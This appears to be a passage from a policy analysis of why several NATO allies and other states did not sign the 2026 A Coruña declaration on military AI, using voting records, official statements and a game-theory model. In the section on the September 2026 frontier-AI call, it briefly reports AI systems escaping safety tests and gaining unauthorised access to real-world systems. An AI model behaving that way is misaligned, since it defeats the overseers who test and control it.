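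Canada is the stronger of the two counterexamples, because Waldersee names it among the states that signed on 5 February. Denmark may have signed that day too, but Spain's list has no dates. If it signed several weeks later, its hesitation would partly support the explanation. It is also unclear when Finland, Norway and Sweden signed. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed on 5 February, only 19 days after Trump threatened them.

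A defender of the explanation can reply that open pressure may push a state towards other partners. A government already in a public dispute with Washington has less goodwill to protect and needs partners elsewhere. For Denmark, those partners were the European governments that had supported it over Greenland, several of which were about to sign. Horowitz and Kahn similarly think Spain and the Netherlands may be unsure whether to keep relying on an unpredictable United States or to pursue their security goals more independently. Poland and the Baltic states had no comparable quarrel with Washington, so they had more to lose by starting one.

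The reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test. If US pressure can lead one ally to sign and another to abstain, it can account for almost any list of signatories, unless the explanation also predicts which allies will do which. The reply does imply that the allies most likely not to sign are those that depend heavily on the United States and are still on good terms with it. Poland and the Baltic states match that description. But so do four countries that signed: Romania and Bulgaria, which look to Washington for protection against Russia, and Japan and the Philippines, which look to it for protection against China.

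Canada may also have signed because it had already put staff and effort into the subject, whatever it thought of Trump. In March 2024 the states that had endorsed the Political Declaration planned three working groups, with Canada, Austria, Bahrain, Portugal and the United States as chairs, according to Akin Gump. Of those five, only Bahrain and the United States are missing from Spain's list, so the same explanation may apply to Austria and Portugal.

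## The case that the text, military competition or procedure kept states away

Yasmin Afina told Reuters that the list of signatories was short because some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Afina is a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and advised on the summit process.

Afina was well placed to know because, as an adviser on the process, she probably heard delegations' objections to the text. She named no states, though. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli, the head of UNIDIR's security and technology programme, had foreseen the problem at the Seoul summit in September 2024, when he told Lee that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon".

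### What changed in the text

According to Just Security, the organisers recognised that the Seoul Blueprint had little detail on how to put its principles into practice, and they intended the 2026 A Coruña declaration to be more concrete. The Blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), covers most of the same subjects as the declaration, so the two can be compared point by point.

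| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal reviews | "Encourage the development" of review procedures (point 11) | "Conduct legal reviews", consistent with each state's obligations and procedures (paragraph 16) |
| Records | Personnel should be able to trace a system's outputs (9f) | "Maintain audit trails and documentation", with incident reporting (18) |
| Certification | "Commit to engaging in further discussions" on testing, accreditation and other measures (10) | Put testing requirements into procurement, with certification "where appropriate" (15) |
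| National focal point | None, only a general call for national strategies and policies (8) | "Encourage the designation" of one, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer (21) |

The later A Coruña document calls for more than the Seoul document on all four subjects. On testing, for example, it invites states to change how they buy equipment, while the Seoul document mainly promises further talks.

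This could matter to a defence ministry even though neither document is binding. It is hard to show that a government has failed to promote dialogue, but a member of parliament can ask who the Chief Responsible AI Officer is, or whether the army keeps an audit trail for its new drones. An official who expects such questions and knows the answers will be embarrassing has a reason to advise against signing. Many ministries could be in that position, since, according to RSIS (2025), only a few countries can conduct legal reviews of new weapons.

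The qualifying phrases in the later text reduce the difference a good deal. Of the four paragraphs, only the one on audit trails has no softening words of its own, so it is the clearest new demand.

The 2026 text is weaker than the Blueprint in some places. For example, it leaves out the Blueprint's mention of human "control over the use of force". But it also omits the Blueprint's statement that work on responsible AI does not hamper research and innovation, a reassurance that some governments may have valued.

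The earlier summits are some evidence against Afina's explanation. Governments also described the Blueprint as more action-oriented than the 2023 Call to Action, yet the number of endorsements rose from 57 to 61. Perhaps the 2026 text was too action-oriented for some states in a way the Blueprint was not. But Ghana, Senegal and Ecuador accepted it and Estonia did not, which would be surprising if the main worry was a lack of staff and expertise.

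The Czech deputy foreign minister, Marie Chatardová, supported the declaration at the summit, and the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Deputy Minister Marie Chatardová Addresses the Summit on the Military Use* (2026) presents the declaration's "concrete recommendations" as a merit. Much of the content should have been familiar to NATO members. In Revista Española de Defensa, Spain's chief of defence staff, Teodoro López Calderón, describes traceability, accountability and reliability as mandatory for any AI system within the alliance. "Mandatory" may overstate how strictly NATO members apply these principles, but an ally that had accepted them would have little reason to be alarmed by audit trails.

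Discomfort with the text seems a more plausible explanation for some of the states outside NATO that endorsed the undemanding 2023 document and then dropped out. It could still have influenced an individual ally's decision if a paragraph conflicted with a national programme or policy.

### The nuclear clause

China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint may be the clearest case of a state rejecting a REAIM document because of its wording. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to Point 5, which calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons.

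The Chinese government did not confirm this at the time. In Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles without explaining why it had not endorsed the document. Fox News (2024) also reported that the spokesperson gave no reason. Beijing had avoided direct official statements on AI and nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. But it can't have found the basic principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons unacceptable, because Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed it in November 2024, two months after Seoul.

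The A Coruña declaration has no nuclear clause. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals. These states all voted against or abstained on Resolution 80/23, a 2025 General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

China did not sign even after the clause it had reportedly objected to was gone. Either it had other objections by 2026, or the clause was never as important as outsiders thought.

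Paragraph 4 still refers indirectly to nuclear weapons. It takes note of the Global Commission's report "and the recommendations therein", one of which is a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A cautious Chinese lawyer might have preferred to leave this reference out, but France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, signed anyway.

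### China's other possible reasons

Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official, led the Chinese delegation in Coruña. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the foreign ministry's account of what Li said there. He called for human control of weapons, an end to the pursuit of "absolute military advantage", and a role for the UN in building a broad consensus. The account does not explain why China didn't sign.

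Geopolitechs also summarises a more direct explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily. Jin argues that the principles are vague, that the framework could entrench Western dominance, and that China needs room to catch up in military AI. He adds that both China and the United States saw little value in a declaration that wouldn't be binding in practice. These arguments don't fit together well, because a declaration too weak to be worth signing would hardly stop China from catching up. Jin is a journalist, not a government spokesperson, so his article is weak evidence of the official reasoning.

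China's proposals suggest that it had no great problem with the declaration's practical recommendations. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports risk assessments, personnel training, and a testing system based on levels of risk, and the declaration recommends much the same.

The larger differences are over principles and venue. China says all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, and its defence ministry repeated this position a month after the summit, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The declaration refers only to human judgement and appropriate involvement. China also wants a framework that every state can help write. At the UN talks in June, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for "universal participation", according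 to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

China's voting record is consistent with a preference for the UN. Bruun and colleagues list the five states that voted against Resolution 80/58 and the five that abstained, and China is in neither group. But China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, which also came from outside the UN, so the venue alone doesn't explain its absence in 2026.

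### Military competition as a prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". They want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, are each developing a targeting system. Each can restrain itself, by spending months on testing and legal review, or race to put the system into service. In each pair of illustrative numbers below, the first is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

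| | B restrains itself | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint.

The dilemma gives good reason to doubt that states will restrain themselves, but it doesn't explain well why they would refuse to sign a non-binding text. A state can sign the declaration and still race, because no inspector will check what it does and no court will enforce paragraph 15. If signing changes none of the numbers in the table, a state has no military reason to refuse.

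The model can explain a missing signature if a state that signs and then races faces some penalty, such as criticism in parliament or from allies. If the penalty is *r*, a signatory that races gets 4 − *r* against a restrained rival, compared with 3 for restraint, and 2 − *r* against a racing rival, compared with 1. Signing therefore leads to restraint only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is smaller, the signatory still races but incurs the penalty, so it would be slightly better off not signing unless the signature also brings some goodwill.

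A country that borders Russia might worry about a large *r*. Russia did not take part in the A Coruña summit, and a neighbour that signed and felt bound by its promise could restrain itself while Russia raced, which would lower the neighbour's result in the table from 2 to 1. This is probably the best military argument against signing, but it assumes that a government would feel strongly bound by a list of invitations with exceptions for national security.

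The model also assumes that restraint is a military sacrifice. This is partly true, because testing takes time, but an army also benefits from knowing that its software works. Minister Brekelmans told the summit that soldiers must be able to trust AI in the field (*Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, 2026). If testing and good records add more than 1 to the value of restraint in the table, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma.

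Brekelmans was describing a problem governments face, and the Reuters report doesn't show him giving it as the reason for the missing signatures. He also said that developing AI quickly and working on its responsible use "go hand-in-hand", and his country signed. He had raised a similar concern in Seoul, where he asked how to deal with states that don't comply. Sixty-one governments still endorsed the Seoul document, so competition can explain the later fall in support only if it had intensified or begun to matter more to governments. That is possible, given how quickly military AI has advanced, but accounts of the 2026 summit contain no direct evidence of it.

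### Why Ukraine could sign

Ukraine has more to lose from falling behind Russia than any state that stayed away, and it signed on the first day. It also uses AI in combat. Brekelmans opened his speech with Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber fleet on 1 June 2025 with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. By his account, the drones had been trained to recognise strategic bombers and navigated autonomously.

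The declaration would not forbid a Ukrainian drone attack on bombers at airfields. It does not ban autonomous weapons or set a minimum level of human control. Ukraine could test its drones quickly, approve them for such an attack, keep records, and reasonably say that it was following the recommendations.

The Ukrainian government does not seem to have published an explanation for its signature in A Coruña, but its views are fairly clear from a submission to the UN the year before. Ukraine wrote that it develops and uses military AI exclusively for self-defence. It listed dangers including a new arms race, cyberattacks on AI systems, and too much reliance on AI in decisions. It also warned that the hasty use of weapons with poor target identification could kill more civilians. With Russian forces on its territory, Ukraine has a direct interest in international support for rules against such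 weapons, whether or not Russia accepts them.

Signing also helps Ukraine contrast its conduct with Russia's. The Association of Reintegration of Crimea (2026), a Ukrainian non-governmental group, makes this argument, presenting the declaration as part of a wider effort to keep military AI within the law and accusing Russia of ignoring legal limits. Ukraine also depends on weapons and money from many of the other signatories, so it may value their goodwill more than a country at peace would.

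These incentives are unusual, so military competition may still have affected other states' decisions. But South Korea helped found the summits and also signed, despite its confrontation with North Korea, so an acute military threat was not enough to keep a state away.

(Ukraine's submission also complicates the 2023 count. It claims to have supported the Call to Action, but the Dutch government's list doesn't include it. If Ukraine joined after the Dutch compiled their list, there may have been other late endorsements in 2023 as well.)

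### Slow procedures

Some states may also not have signed even though they had no objection to the text. Before a government endorses a document like this, its foreign ministry normally consults the defence ministry and often the lawyers of both. The 2026 text would have needed more consultation than the Call to Action because it covers procurement, testing, data protection and relations with industry, which officials in several departments might have wanted to check.

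Ministers were due to finalise the text only on the last day of the summit. Most delegations had presumably seen a draft before they travelled, but if the wording changed late, a delegation without authority to accept the changes would have had only hours to get new instructions.

Some governments may not have had a settled position. Bruun and colleagues note that only 31 UN member states sent their views when the secretary-general asked about military AI in 2025, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. They suggest that states have more capacity, or more developed positions, on autonomous weapons than on military AI more broadly.

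Bad weather may also have delayed visiting ministers, as it did Spain's, and left some delegations without anyone senior enough to approve the text. But governments could add their names later without travelling to Spain, so the February storm can't explain why a state still hadn't signed by November.

The ten late signatures are the best evidence that procedure mattered. Five came within three weeks, as one would expect if some approvals were nearly ready when the summit closed. A government that still had not signed by November had probably given the declaration a low priority or decided against it, even if it blamed paperwork.

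### The UN as an alternative

A government may also have preferred to spend its time on the UN talks. These were a new option in 2026. Klare describes the June meeting in Geneva as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Every member state could take part, including Russia, which is an advantage for a country that wants rules its rivals might also accept. According to Bruun and colleagues, some contributors to the secretary-general's report worried that initiatives outside the UN would fragment the discussion.

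RSIS calls this explanation misleading, because the two sponsors of the UN resolutions also co-chair REAIM. It sees the resolutions as complementing the summits by bringing their ideas to more states. The Spanish hosts took a similar view. At the closing session, Alberto Ucelay, a director general in the foreign ministry, called for the summit's conclusions to inform the UN debates.

The reply shows what the sponsors intended, but other governments may have treated the two processes as alternatives anyway. A small ministry with one arms control expert might well save that person's time for the UN. It could also hope that a single forum would eventually replace the others, a possibility that GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) raised after the June talks. (GCSP is the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that trains officials.)

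But endorsing the declaration would not have stopped any state from taking part in the UN talks in Geneva. Austria, which has led the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, was not on the 2023 list but signed in 2026. For a government that liked the text, the UN talks were at most a reason to delay signing.

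## How the explanations fare against what the allies did elsewhere

Whatever reason kept a government off Spain's list should also have affected some of its other decisions. For instance, a government too worried about Washington to sign a non-binding text in February would probably also have avoided other texts on AI that Washington disliked.

| Reason for not signing | What the missing allies should have done elsewhere |
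| --- | --- |
| Fear of displeasing Washington | Avoided other AI texts that the United States opposed (and states close to Trump should have stayed off Spain's list too) |
| Waiting for US policy to become clearer | Held back on other AI texts while US policy was unsettled |
| No American diplomats asking for signatures | Supported texts that came up for a scheduled vote, but missed those that needed a separate decision |
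| A text that was too concrete | Supported general statements on military AI, but not detailed ones |
| Military competition | Resisted limits on other weapons as well, including before 2025 |
| Slow procedures | Shown no consistent pattern of policy |

Some of these predictions overlap. A state that voted for talks at the UN and then didn't sign in A Coruña would fit at least three of the six rows, so the tests are better at weakening an explanation than at identifying the right one.

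### The vote on Resolution 80/58

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on the draft of Resolution 80/58 on 6 November 2025. The United States had switched to voting no. All seven missing European allies voted yes, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). All seven were also co-sponsors, meaning that they had put their names on the draft. (The official total is 163 votes in favour, three fewer than Klare reported.)

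The committee also voted separately on 14 of the draft's paragraphs. The United States opposed eight, casting the only vote against three of them, abstained on five and supported one. The seven allies voted for all 14. In December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations press release lists none of the missing allies among the opponents or abstainers. Thailand and New Zealand also voted yes in committee but did not co-sponsor the text.

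The 2024 resolution is a weaker test because Washington still supported it. Only North Korea and Russia opposed that draft in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The two years' votes show that few states followed the United States when it changed sides. Support in committee fell from 165 votes to 163. In the full Assembly, it rose from 159, as recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), to 167.

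This seriously weakens the idea that allies simply avoid AI texts that Washington opposes. Six of the seven were among the draft's original sponsors, and may have signed on before they knew how the United States would vote. But the US delegation had criticised such efforts ten days before the vote, and any of the seven could still have abstained.

The vote also makes the waiting explanation look a little odd. In November these governments knew the clear American position and voted the other way. It isn't obvious why they would then need to know Washington's view of a voluntary text drafted outside the UN, as the United States had said it preferred. The explanation still holds if the allies were waiting for something more practical, such as the rules for American AI systems they planned to buy.

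A defender of the fear explanation can reply that voting yes was safe. Poland voted with 162 other states, including every NATO member except the United States, so abstaining would have stood out more. Voting against the United States was also routine at the UN that autumn. The United States cast the only no vote on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, against 168 in favour, and only Israel joined it in voting no on preventing an arms race in outer space. The seven voted yes both times. If they could do this regularly without consequences, their vote on military AI is weak evidence of how they would weigh joining a much shorter list of signatories in February, after the Greenland crisis.

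I think this reply rescues part of the explanation.

 American opposition alone clearly did not deter these allies in November, but a more exposed signature at a tenser moment might have been different.

The vote fits the other explanations more easily. A government could welcome more talks at the UN and still dislike a text that calls for audit trails. A diplomat in New York also has to respond when the chair calls a vote, while a ministry could leave Spain's request unanswered indefinitely.

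### Sponsors that did not sign

Sixty-four states sponsored the draft of Resolution 80/58. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 states that endorsed the declaration in A Coruña, and 41 of them were sponsors. The other four, Ecuador, Ghana, Panama and Senegal, were among the 129 UN members that did not sponsor the draft. Sponsorship is therefore a very good guide to which states might sign, but it doesn't distinguish the NATO allies that signed from those that didn't, because all 31 members other than the United States were sponsors.

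Outside NATO, 17 sponsors of the UN text signed the declaration and 16 did not. The 16 include Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Monaco, Palau and San Marino. So it was fairly common to support the UN text and then not sign the declaration. Brazil, Monaco and Estonia are unlikely to share a single political motive, so it is plausible that at least some of the countries that didn't sign saw the declaration as a low priority or were satisfied with the UN talks.

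### Earlier votes on weapons

The military competition explanation does better on votes about actual weapons. On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump returned to office, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, although the resolution only created a forum for discussion. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so the four were not copying it.

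Two other NATO members, Romania and Turkey, also abstained, but both later signed in A Coruña. Four of the six abstainers are therefore missing from Spain's list, compared with three of the 25 other allies, excluding the United States. If the seven missing allies were drawn at random from the 31, four or more would be abstainers about 1.4 per cent of the time.

That figure overstates the evidence. Anyone who compares Spain's list with enough old votes will eventually find a match. The Baltic states and Poland also tend to take similar positions on defence, so they are closer to one or two independent cases than to four. Still, the match is closer than any in the vote on Resolution 80/58, and it suggests that the four had reservations about rules for military AI before the US administration changed.

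The pattern is less clear in a vote on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution supporting the treaty that bans them, with only Russia and the United States against. Eight NATO members abstained: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland again, along with Finland, Greece, Romania and Turkey. Four of the eight signed the declaration in A Coruña. Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia voted in favour of the resolution, so a general dislike of weapons limits doesn't explain why they didn't sign the declaration.

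Ukraine abstained in both votes and still signed the declaration, which doesn't restrict any weapon.

### The seven states of the Gdańsk Declaration

In June 2026 the leaders of Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Sweden issued a joint statement on the defence of NATO's eastern flank. The Swedish government's *Gdańsk Declaration* describes Russia as "the most significant, direct, and long-term threat" to the region. The leaders call NATO the cornerstone of their collective defence and consider closer cooperation with transatlantic partners crucial for deterring Russia. They promise to work more closely with Ukraine on drones but do not mention AI.

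Of the seven, only Finland, Romania and Sweden signed in A Coruña. All seven hold the same view of Russia and of the alliance, so that view can't explain why only some of them signed.

| State | Signed in A Coruña | Abstained on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Abstained on cluster munitions, 2025 | Faced Trump's Greenland tariff threat, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
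| Sweden | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Romania | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estonia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latvia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lithuania | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Finland and Sweden differ from the missing four in two ways. They did not abstain on autonomous weapons, which fits the explanation about military competition. Trump had also threatened them over Greenland, which fits the argument that governments already in a public dispute with him had less goodwill to protect.

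Romania is a problem for both accounts because it matches Poland in every column except the signature. Another column, such as a land border with Russia, could separate the two, since Romania has none, but Finland has a very long one and would not fit the pattern. With only seven states, some combination of differences will always fit.

The four absent countries seem too close together for their absences to be separate oversights. If seven of the 31 allies had each forgotten to sign independently, the chance that these particular four would all be among them is about 1 in 900. The coincidence is less unlikely than that, because a different group of neighbours would have looked just as suspicious. Still, the four probably had a reason in common or paid attention to one another, which need not mean a joint policy. An official in Riga who saw that Tallinn, Vilnius and Warsaw had not signed could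 reasonably have decided that the declaration was not urgent.

### What Lithuania and Finland wrote

Lithuania set out its views on military AI in a submission to the UN secretary-general ten months before the summit. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) contains the submissions received by 11 April 2025. Finland is the only other Gdańsk state among them, but the other five may have written after the deadline, since the UN put later submissions on a website instead.

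Most of Lithuania's letter reads like that of a government that would sign. In it, Lithuania supported principles of responsible use, training for personnel, and global action involving companies and academics as well as states. It also affirmed NATO's six principles for military AI, which include traceability and reliability. It was "highly supportive" of the US-led Political Declaration, praised its measures on legal reviews and oversight, and strongly encouraged more states to join.

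In the last sentence, Lithuania is more cautious and warns against "unnecessary excessive restrictions" that would slow innovation in AI, especially when irresponsible states will not limit themselves. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña, and it is the best evidence from the words of an ally that did not sign that competition could have mattered.

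Finland's letter gives more space to cyberattacks and disinformation. In it, Finland calls for national principles and frameworks to ensure that military AI complies with international law, and for states to take human rights strongly into account when they write regulations. Finland, which signed, and Lithuania, which did not, therefore differ in emphasis in the direction one would expect.

The difference looks smaller next to the letters from other signatories. Germany wrote that technological progress "must not be hampered", and France wanted to protect research from overly broad prohibitions, yet both signed on the first day. Worry about excessive restrictions evidently did not keep either from signing, though in their letters neither linked it to the behaviour of irresponsible states as directly as Lithuania did.

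Lithuania's letter also does not mention REAIM, even though Lithuania had endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. It preferred the American framework, and work on that stopped later in 2025. Perhaps Lithuania cared about responsible military AI mainly as an American-led project and lost interest when the US did. That would be American influence without fear or a request to stay away. But this is a guess from one letter, and it would not obviously apply to Slovakia or Montenegro.

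Ten NATO members have submissions in the UN volume, and all except Lithuania signed. Of the 21 others, again leaving out the United States, six did not sign. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that governments with a worked-out position found it easier to sign.

### Members of Trump's Board of Peace

The fear explanation also implies that governments with close ties to Trump would have been reluctant to sign. Membership of the Board of Peace is a rough indicator of such ties. Trump announced the Board in January 2026 as part of a plan for Gaza, though its charter also covers other conflicts. Dawn's *26 countries, including Pakistan, named founding members of Trump-led ‘Board of Peace’* (2026) lists the founding members that the Board announced on 28 January, eight days before the declaration.

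Seven of the Board's founding members are on Spain's list: Albania, Armenia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Morocco, Pakistan and Turkey. Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Turkey are the only NATO members among the founders apart from the United States, so the allies that had most visibly joined a Trump project all signed. None of the seven allies missing from Spain's list was a founding member.

This is evidence against the idea that closeness to Trump kept allies from signing, but it is not good evidence that closeness helped. Of the 31 allies, 24 signed, so four picked at random would all be signatories about a third of the time.

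A government that had just shown Trump public support by joining the Board may also have had less to fear from signing a technical document that he was unlikely to read. Trump did punish at least one government for its words that month. Dawn reports that he withdrew Canada's invitation to the Board, citing a speech in which Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against economic coercion by major powers. A cautious official in Warsaw could have taken that as a warning, though a speech criticizing Trump's methods is much more provocative than a list of recommendations on software testing.

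Outside NATO, the pattern is less favourable to the sceptics. Ten of the Board's founders endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, and six of them are missing from the 2026 list: Azerbaijan, El Salvador, Jordan, Kuwait, Mongolia and Qatar. That is 60 per cent, compared with 37 per cent of the other 2023 endorsers, excluding the United States. But three of the six are Arab states, and support for REAIM fell across the Arab world, including in countries that did not join the Board.

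### The September 2026 call on frontier AI

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call for tighter control of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, along with the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They want mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance.

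The United States did not sign, and the proposed body is much closer to the "centralized control" that the US delegation had warned about at the UN than anything in the A Coruña declaration. Estonia reportedly signed, which would mean that at least one ally missing from the A Coruña declaration was willing to sign an ambitious AI statement without the United States.

The comparison is limited because the September call was about civilian companies and their models, not armed forces, and came seven months later, after AI systems had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Estonia may have feared annoying Washington in February and worried less about it by September. But Spain's list was still open in the autumn, and Estonia was not on it in mid-November. Either Estonia objected specifically to the military text, or nobody in Tallinn had gone back to that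 text.

The September absences also show the risk of inferring a government's motives from a missing signature. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had all signed in A Coruña, but none was on the September list when the Dutch government published it. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself, yet an observer with only the list might have concluded that Britain opposed international oversight or feared Washington.

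### Whether the missing allies were in A Coruña

All these comparisons assume the missing allies considered the declaration and chose not to sign it. Of the seven, only North Macedonia is confirmed to have attended the summit. If Poland or Latvia sent no delegation, its absence from the list may reflect a decision about travel and staff time, made weeks before ministers settled the text. The wording of paragraph 18 and the mood in Washington on 5 February would then have had little to do with it.

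A government that attended and liked the text may still not have got round to signing. This is most plausible for Montenegro and North Macedonia, which have small administrations and did not abstain on weapons votes as the other four did. Slovakia is harder to explain. It voted with its allies on military AI and supported the cluster munitions resolution, and two of its neighbours, the Czech Republic and Hungary, signed.

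## Whether a short list of signatories weakens the declaration

A non-binding declaration can show rivals and defence companies that many governments accept a standard, organise practical help between armed forces, or prepare the way for binding rules. People who disagree about the value of the A Coruña declaration seem to disagree mostly about which of these purposes it was meant to serve. A list of 45 signatories is a bigger problem for some of these purposes than for others.

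### The list as a measure of political will

RSIS treats endorsement as a measure of support for limits on military AI, and finds the current level worrying. It thinks governments lost momentum during the months of delay before the summit. But it doesn't conclude that REAIM has become irrelevant, because middle powers started the summits and can keep them going.

Just Security argued shortly before the summit that the American withdrawal had made a global "norm cascade" harder to achieve. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink applied this term to international politics in 1998. In their account, a norm spreads slowly at first, while its supporters persuade governments one at a time. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow quickly because they don't want to be conspicuous outsiders. They thought this faster spread rarely begins before about a third of all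 states have adopted the norm.

A third of the UN's 193 members, rounded up, is 65. The Seoul Blueprint fell four states short of that number, and the A Coruña declaration is 20 short. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and endorsing a list of invitations is a weak form of adopting a norm. Still, it suggests why the fall in endorsements since 2024 could matter more than its size implies.

Finnemore and Sikkink also thought that some states count for more than others, namely those without which a norm can't achieve its purpose. The United States is a good candidate here. Just Security points out that much of the world's AI technology comes from there, and that without Washington or Beijing no major military power is strongly engaged in REAIM. (France and the United Kingdom might object to that description.)

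Readers can't tell from the list whether a missing government opposed the declaration or just paid it little attention, and all the missing allies had voted for the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI. The drop in endorsements is therefore decent evidence that fewer governments gave REAIM priority, and weaker evidence that they had turned against limits on military AI.

### Going on without the great powers

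Horowitz and Kahn think the middle powers should continue with REAIM regardless of what Washington and Beijing do. They argue that most armed forces want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, but are adopting it under a patchwork of policies, or none, and have few chances to learn from each other. UN talks concentrate on regulation and move slowly, so diplomats could write rules for systems that no longer resemble the ones in use. REAIM brings diplomats together with the people who build and operate the systems.

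Horowitz and Kahn think REAIM's organizers should keep inviting the United States and China without worrying much about how fully they participate. They concede that this could make a broad international consensus less likely, but they think it would be a mistake to scale REAIM back until American policy settles.

They also suggest that REAIM take over some of the capacity building once done under the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The revised version of November 2023 has ten measures, which overlap heavily with the A Coruña recommendations. The measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, staff training, testing throughout a system's life, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

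The Political Declaration's supporters included close US allies such as Japan and Australia, but also Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Unlike the REAIM documents, the Political Declaration was followed by a plenary meeting and working groups where officials could raise practical questions, until the work stopped in 2025.

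Capacity building could mean, for example, that Dutch military lawyers show colleagues in Ghana how to review an AI-enabled weapon. Ghana's reviews would be no worse without Estonia's signature. If capacity building is REAIM's main purpose, the number of signatories matters less than whether the capable ones are willing to teach. Some of the experience is still available, since the signatories include Austria, Canada and Portugal, three of the five states due to chair the American working groups.

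Getting information from American suppliers is harder. A ministry that buys an American targeting system needs the company to disclose how it tested the software and to warn the ministry of updates, and a seminar in The Hague can't provide that information. Customers have more bargaining power if they ask for the same things together, so the length of the list matters somewhat even for practical work. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom are all on Spain's list, which helps, but Poland would have been a useful addition.

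### A text too weak for the number to matter

A third group of critics thinks the declaration asks for too little, and would think so even if it had 90 signatures. RSIS compared the declaration with *Responsible by Design*, the report of the Global Commission on REAIM, and found only two of the report's five core recommendations in the declaration. HCSS, the research centre in The Hague that served as the Commission's secretariat, says the report took 18 months. The Dutch prime minister announced the report at the UN Security Council in September 2025.

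| Core recommendation of the Commission | Where it appears in the declaration |
| --- | --- |
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Paragraphs 8–10 |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Paragraphs 12, 15 and 19–21 |
| Conclude a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nowhere |
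| Set up a permanent dialogue | Nowhere |
| Build a central network of experts to spread knowledge and skills | Nowhere |

The call for a binding nuclear agreement is the most important of the three omissions, but France and the United Kingdom would very probably not have signed a declaration that included it. Both voted against Resolution 80/23, in which the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Critics who want a stronger text may have to accept even fewer signatories.

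The other two omissions are harder to defend. RSIS attributes them to states' wariness of paying for new international bodies. But REAIM has met for two days about every year and a half, and between meetings an official with a question about testing has no obvious place to ask it. Just Security had suggested a year-round dialogue that would include companies and academics.

Some civil-society groups want different limits. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, calls for new international law to ensure human control over the use of force, including a treaty banning "killer robots". The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, published in June 2026, calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, including systems that only recommend targets. It says "no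 technical or procedural fixes" can effectively prevent the harm, because AI leads people to approve killing at great speed and scale.

If they are right, much of the declaration is irrelevant, since testing, audit trails and risk assessments are all technical or procedural fixes. Their claim seems too strong as a general rule. A check on the age of database entries could stop an army from bombing a school that used to be a barracks. It would help an officer who has thirty seconds to consider each target less, and the declaration sets no minimum time for that decision.

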